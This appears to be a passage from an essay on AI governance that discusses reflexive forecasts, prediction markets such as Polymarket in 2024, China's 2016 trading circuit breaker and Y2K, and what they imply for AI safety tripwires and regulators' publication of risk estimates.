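The evidence was also stronger than it looked that evening. The commission found signs of heat damage to the seals after every earlier launch below 61°F (16°C), but after only 4 of the 21 launches in warmer weather. The engineers had mostly shown the flights with damage, which hid how rare damage was in warm weather. An AI regulator could guard against a similar failure by requiring developers to forward any written safety objection from their staff, the decision that overruled it, and the full test data.

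### Forecasts that change what they predict

A weather forecast cannot change the weather, but a forecast about AI can change what companies and governments do. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, analyses this feedback, known as reflexivity. In an ordinary forecasting model, the outcome depends on its causes and chance. In a reflexive one, it also depends on the published probability:

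outcome = f(causes, published probability, chance)

A prediction can therefore help prevent the event it describes. Suppose a forecaster publishes a 20 per cent chance of a serious break-in. The government acts whenever the published figure is above 10 per cent, and its action prevents 60 per cent of the risk. The true chance falls to 8 per cent, so in 92 out of 100 such cases no break-in happens and the forecaster appears to have exaggerated. If she allows for the government's response and publishes 8 per cent, the government does nothing and the true chance stays at 20 per cent, so no number she could publish would be accurate.

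The Year 2000 computer problem led to a similar argument. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that could not handle the new date, and few serious failures followed. People still disagree about how much trouble the repairs prevented and how much the warnings had exaggerated the risk.

The best remedy is to publish two conditional forecasts, 20 per cent if the government does nothing and 8 per cent if it acts. Acting leaves the higher forecast untested, as with Abaluck's pause, so investigators should also look for the fault that prompted the warning. If engineers find an unprotected connection to a hospital's network during a halt, the warning was sound even though no patient was harmed.

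Published probabilities can also make an outcome more likely. Everyone sees the same market price and knows that others see it too. After Joe Biden's poor debate performance in June 2024, Polymarket's price for his withdrawal from the presidential race rose from about 19 to about 50 cents within roughly a day. Donors and party leaders could then treat his withdrawal as a serious possibility because the price had risen. Nechepurenko admits that nobody can separate the price's effect from those of the debate, the polls and the news coverage.

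A visible threshold can cause panic as people rush to act before it is reached. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that suspended share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Regulators meant the rule to calm investors, but many analysts thought it did the opposite, because people rushed to sell before the next halt. Trading closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. Developers could react to an AI tripwire in the same way, hurrying to finish their training runs if they saw the probability nearing the level that triggers a pause.

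Markets may attract the most attention when their prices are least reliable. Nechepurenko argues that Polymarket's 2024 election market was most influential in the summer of that year, when small trades could still move the price a lot. He proposes judging a sudden price change by multiplying three measures: whether the change lasts, how much traders agree on its direction, and how widely the money is spread among them. Trump's price jumped by about 11 cents after the debate and again after the attempt on his life in July, but only the second jump remained after four hours.

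The idea is useful, but Nechepurenko's scores are rough estimates because he had no direct data on how concentrated the trading was. One-sided trading also raises the score, and a manipulator could create such trading with several accounts. His evidence comes from elections and finance, so the effect on AI developers is still a guess.

He discusses limits on each trader's stake, disclosure requirements and rules about which contracts exchanges may list. Stake limits would make it harder for one rich trader to start a panic, but they would not stop thousands of people from reacting badly to an accurate price. A government that uses market prices could do more by publishing an average over several days, with the amount traded and its planned response. Scheduled publication would also give officials time to prepare, although they would have to keep the figures secret until publication so that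 nobody could trade on them. If a warning concerns a break-in already under way, the regulator should send it straight to the people who can stop the attack and publish it once they have stopped it, without waiting for the schedule.
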